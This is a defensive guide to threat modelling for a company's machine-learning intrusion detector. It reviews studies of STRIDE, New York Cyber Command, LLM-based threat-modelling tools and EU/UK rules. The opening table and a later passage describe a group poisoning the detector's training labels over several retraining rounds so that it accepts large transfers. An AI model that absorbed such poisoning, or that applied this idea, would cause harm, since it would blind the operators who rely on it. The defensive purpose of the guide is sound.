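| Actor | Hackers | A criminal group that has taken over one office laptop |
| Asset | The model | Customer records, and the labels that the detector learns from |
| Vulnerability | None given | Software labels unflagged flows "harmless", and the company tests new models on the same labels |
| Event | They poison the model | The group sends larger and larger transfers over several rounds of retraining, until the detector accepts very large ones |
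| Risk | High | 4% a year, with a loss of $600,000 |
| Mitigation | Better data validation | Unusual transfers stay out of the training data until an analyst has checked them |
| Test | None given | A tester tries the same attack on a copy of the system |
| Residual risk | None given | Transfers that look ordinary escape the check; the head of security accepts this |

The weak version could describe almost any company with a trained model.

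Even professionals often write vague mitigations. For *The Battle for New York*, a study of New York City's cyber defence organisation, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues asked two of the organisation's leaders to judge 25 defence plans written by staff. The leaders thought that 24 plans would address the threats, but that only 16 had enough detail to be carried out. One security analyst's plan listed "Better change control" with no explanation. A reviewer can catch such items by asking the person who would do the work whether they could start tomorrow.

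Stevens and colleagues also put a fake plan among the real ones to check that the two leaders were paying attention. Both leaders rejected it. The invented company could test its reviewer the same way, as long as somebody removes the fake entry afterwards.

### How many threats teams find and miss

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well 57 master's students used STRIDE. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a publishing system for digital newspapers. They worked from about 50 pages of documentation, first in a four-hour lab session and then at home for about ten days. Two security experts compared the results with a standard catalogue of threats.

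The average team found 21 correct threats, listed 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. One team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its diagram but also listed 15 incorrect ones, while another found only 8 of 60. Teams that worked longer didn't reliably find more correct threats, so a reviewer shouldn't judge quality by the hours spent.

The students found the method fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Their biggest gap was denial of service, where they overlooked almost three times as many threats as they found. For the invented detector, this category includes blocking legitimate connections and overloading analysts, so the reviewer should give it extra time.

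Tuma and Scandariato (2018) also compared the two variants of STRIDE, per element and per interaction, in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*. They gave 110 master's students the design of a home monitoring system. In a four-hour lab session, 14 teams used STRIDE per element and 13 used STRIDE per interaction.

| Study and group | Teams | Correct threats per hour | Share of listed threats that were correct | Share of existing threats that teams found |
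|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years one and two | 10 | 1.8 | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year three | 4 | 0.5 | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 14 | 4.35 | 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | 13 | 3.27 | 60% | 49% |

The hourly figures are closer than they look. Scandariato and colleagues added up every team member's hours, excluding time spent writing up the threats. Tuma and Scandariato apparently counted the time the team spent together. With about four students in a team, Tuma and Scandariato's figures come to roughly 1.1 and 0.8 threats per person per hour.

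The only statistically significant difference between the two variants was in the share of existing threats found. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students and found no significant difference in speed or correctness, but they couldn't show that the variants were equivalent. This time the per-interaction teams did slightly better. The replication didn't compare missed threats, so only one experiment supports the advantage of the per-element variant.

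A count of threats also doesn't show how important they are. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues used two industrial case studies to compare STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk from the start. Participants found threats at the same rate with both methods, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats.

### Estimating what is missing

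The invented company has no answer key, so it can't calculate what share of the threats it has found. It can make a rough estimate if a reviewer analyses part of the system without seeing the team's list. If the team finds $n_1$ threats, the reviewer finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

The total number of threats can be estimated by multiplying the lengths of two lists and dividing by the number of threats on both. Ecologists use this formula to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose the team found 12 threats to the labelling software and the reviewer found 8, with 6 threats on both lists (illustrative figures). The estimated total is 12 × 8 / 6 = 16. The two lists together contain 14 different threats, so about two are still missing.

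The formula assumes that each threat is equally easy to find and that the lists are independent. But people tend to notice the same obvious threats, which raises $m$ and makes the estimate too low. Even so, if the lists barely overlap, many threats are probably missing from both.

### What happened in New York

The student experiments measured lists of threats, but a company wants to know whether the exercise makes it safer. Stevens and colleagues came closer to answering this at New York City Cyber Command, which protects the city's systems. In 2017 they trained 25 of its 67 employees in Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy. Participants identify the asset that everything else depends on, work out what could stop it working, and plan defences.

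After an hour of group training, each participant applied the method to their own job. This took them 37 minutes on average, and together they proposed 147 mitigations. Participants thought 33% of these were new, 31% would improve existing measures, and the organisation already did the rest well enough. A month later, 20 of the 25 said they used ideas from threat modelling in their daily work.

The researchers then checked the organisation's records 120 days after the study:

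- Staff had installed 1,331 new sensors on machines that nobody had monitored before. The sensors revealed 541 intrusion attempts, and staff responded to them.
- A second login factor, newly introduced for 80 accounts, stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- Outside researchers, invited to look for flaws for 24 hours, found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server.

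These benefits are real, but the study had no control group, so it can't establish how much threat modelling contributed to them. Installing the 1,331 sensors in the same places for any other reason would have revealed the same intrusion attempts, and a second login factor is standard advice. Stevens and colleagues reply that the organisation was already following official security standards and still hadn't taken these steps. That supports their case that the exercise made a difference, although the visiting researchers' attention might have helped too. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been keener than their colleagues.

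Scandariato and colleagues note that Microsoft credits STRIDE with improving its products but has never published figures on its effectiveness. They also cite Shostack's report that most practitioners he worked with at Microsoft had at most two hours of training in threat modelling. The students had more than that, so the threats they missed may be a fair warning for companies that follow Shostack's recommendation to leave the work to engineers, without security experts.

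### What these studies can't show about trained models

None of these experiments tested a system whose main risk came from a trained model. In the first student study, a threat counted as overlooked if it appeared in the standard STRIDE catalogue but not in the team's report. The catalogue didn't include evasion or poisoning, so a team could have got a perfect score without considering either.

The exercise may also be harder for trained models, because both variants of STRIDE direct attention to one element or one pair of elements. Slow training of the detector involves the sensor, the flow store, the labelling software, the training process and the classifier. No experiment here measured how often teams notice a threat that involves five elements.

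The New York results have a similar limit. Records of blocked intrusions show what the defences caught, but they wouldn't reveal an intruder who had trained a detector to ignore their activity. To measure how much the five steps would help the invented company, researchers would have to plant known weaknesses in copies of such a detector and compare teams that use the steps with teams that don't.

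### Drafts written by language models

Language models can now draft a threat model in minutes, and researchers have begun to test them with planted weaknesses of this kind. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram. They tested both on two practice applications with 70 known vulnerabilities in total, without giving either tool the list.

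ThreMoLIA's threats covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, and the Microsoft tool's covered 39. The difference was largest for an AI customer-support feature in one of the applications, where ThreMoLIA covered all ten vulnerabilities and the Microsoft tool covered none. The total of 65 combines the results of two different prompts for one application, though. ThreMoLIA would have covered 61 with only the better of the two prompts.

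The researchers didn't count false positives, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would have got full marks. They also developed the tool they were testing. The applications may have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers changed the names to reduce this risk.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with human work, and the results were less favourable. The threats somewhat resembled those that people had found, but overall performance was low, and the tools were especially poor at finding expert-level threats. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Practice applications contain well-known flaws for students to find, while experts are most useful for finding flaws that depend on an unusual design, such as the detector's automatic labels.

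Language models can be unreliable even at sorting threats into categories, which matters less than finding the threats. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested 52 configurations of eight models on assigning STRIDE categories to threats to 5G mobile networks. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable.

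Models can also invent threats. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that reads a system's code and drafts attack trees. It ties each draft to evidence from the code, rejects entries about components that don't exist, and asks a human expert to mark false positives. The automatic check would reject a threat to a password server that the fictional company doesn't have, but it might accept the claim that visitors to the public website can change the alert threshold, because the website and the threshold both exist. To spot the mistake, a reviewer would have to know that no arrow in the diagram connects them.

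Methods designed for AI systems can also miss threats. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to a small company's system that uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. Nine of OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications were relevant to the system, but no method covered more than four. All three missed supply-chain weaknesses and excessive agency. Excessive agency is the main danger for an assistant that can close alerts and isolate machines.

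The invented company's team should therefore write its own list first and then ask a language model what is missing. If it started from the model's list, people might spend their time correcting that list instead of thinking about the system. The team should check every suggestion against the diagram. It should also decide whether an outside supplier may receive the threat model, because a good one is a guide to the company's weaknesses.

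### Events that should reopen the document

A threat model can be correct on the day of the review and wrong a month later. Before the training in New York, participants typically assessed risks only during audits or when the organisation approved a new system. One of them told Stevens and colleagues that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment". The invented company can avoid this by agreeing in advance which events require a revision (the figures are illustrative):

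| Event | Example | What the team looks at again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a new source | The company adds a public collection of recorded attacks | Who can write to the source, who labels it, and what share of the training data it supplies |
| New feature | The model starts to use the name of the website that a machine contacts | Whether senders can choose the value, and whether changing it would spoil their attack |
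| Changed threshold | The false-positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, and detection from 95% to 97% | The analysts' workload, which rises to about 297 alerts a day when they can review 200 |
| New permission | The assistant gets a third tool, which resets passwords | Harmful sequences of actions; there are now 243 possible sequences of five, up from 32 |
| Incident | Somebody steals a retired model | The likelihood of evasion, and with it the ranking of the threats |

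The team shouldn't revise the document just because it retrains the model each week, which would mean 52 revisions a year. A program can compare each new training set with the previous one and alert the data scientist if a new source appears or one machine's share of the data jumps. An incident at another company can also prompt a review. When attackers tampered with PyTorch Lightning, every team that trained models with it had a reason to look at its own supply chain.

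Most revisions can be small. If each entry lists its assumptions, the team can review only the entries whose assumptions the event has changed. After the theft of an old model, for example, it would look for every entry that assumes the criminal group has no copy. The company should also set a date for a full review, perhaps once a year, because some assumptions, such as those about attackers' skills, go out of date without any event inside the company.

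Somebody has to notice the events. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven developers at the small company what would make them adopt threat modelling. Their answers included templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to the team's existing ticket system. The developers had read a report on the methods but hadn't used them, so these were first impressions. Still, the ticket idea is easy to try. The form for any change to the detector could include a question about whether the change adds a data source, a feature or a permission, or moves a threshold. A "yes" would create a task for the owner of the threat model.

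New York's first solution was even simpler. Within a week, six participants had turned a wall of their main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, with two-week rounds of work. The organisation later moved the board into project-management software.

### Laws and standards that call for this work

Some companies also need this work to meet legal duties. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, protection must cover poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention threat modelling, but a company would find it hard to justify its choice of security measures without something similar.

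An EU amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover. The invented detector probably falls outside both groups, since the Act doesn't treat components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components. That could change if the company also used the detector to evaluate its employees' behaviour, so a new purpose should be one of the events that trigger a review of the threat model.

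The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, explicitly calls for threat modelling. It expects developers and operators to cover attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference, review the results regularly, and repeat the exercise when they introduce or update a setting, which would include changing an alert threshold. ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the code as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. The code is voluntary, and the invented company doesn't have to follow either ETSI document unless a law or contract requires it, but a large customer could make the standard a condition of doing business.
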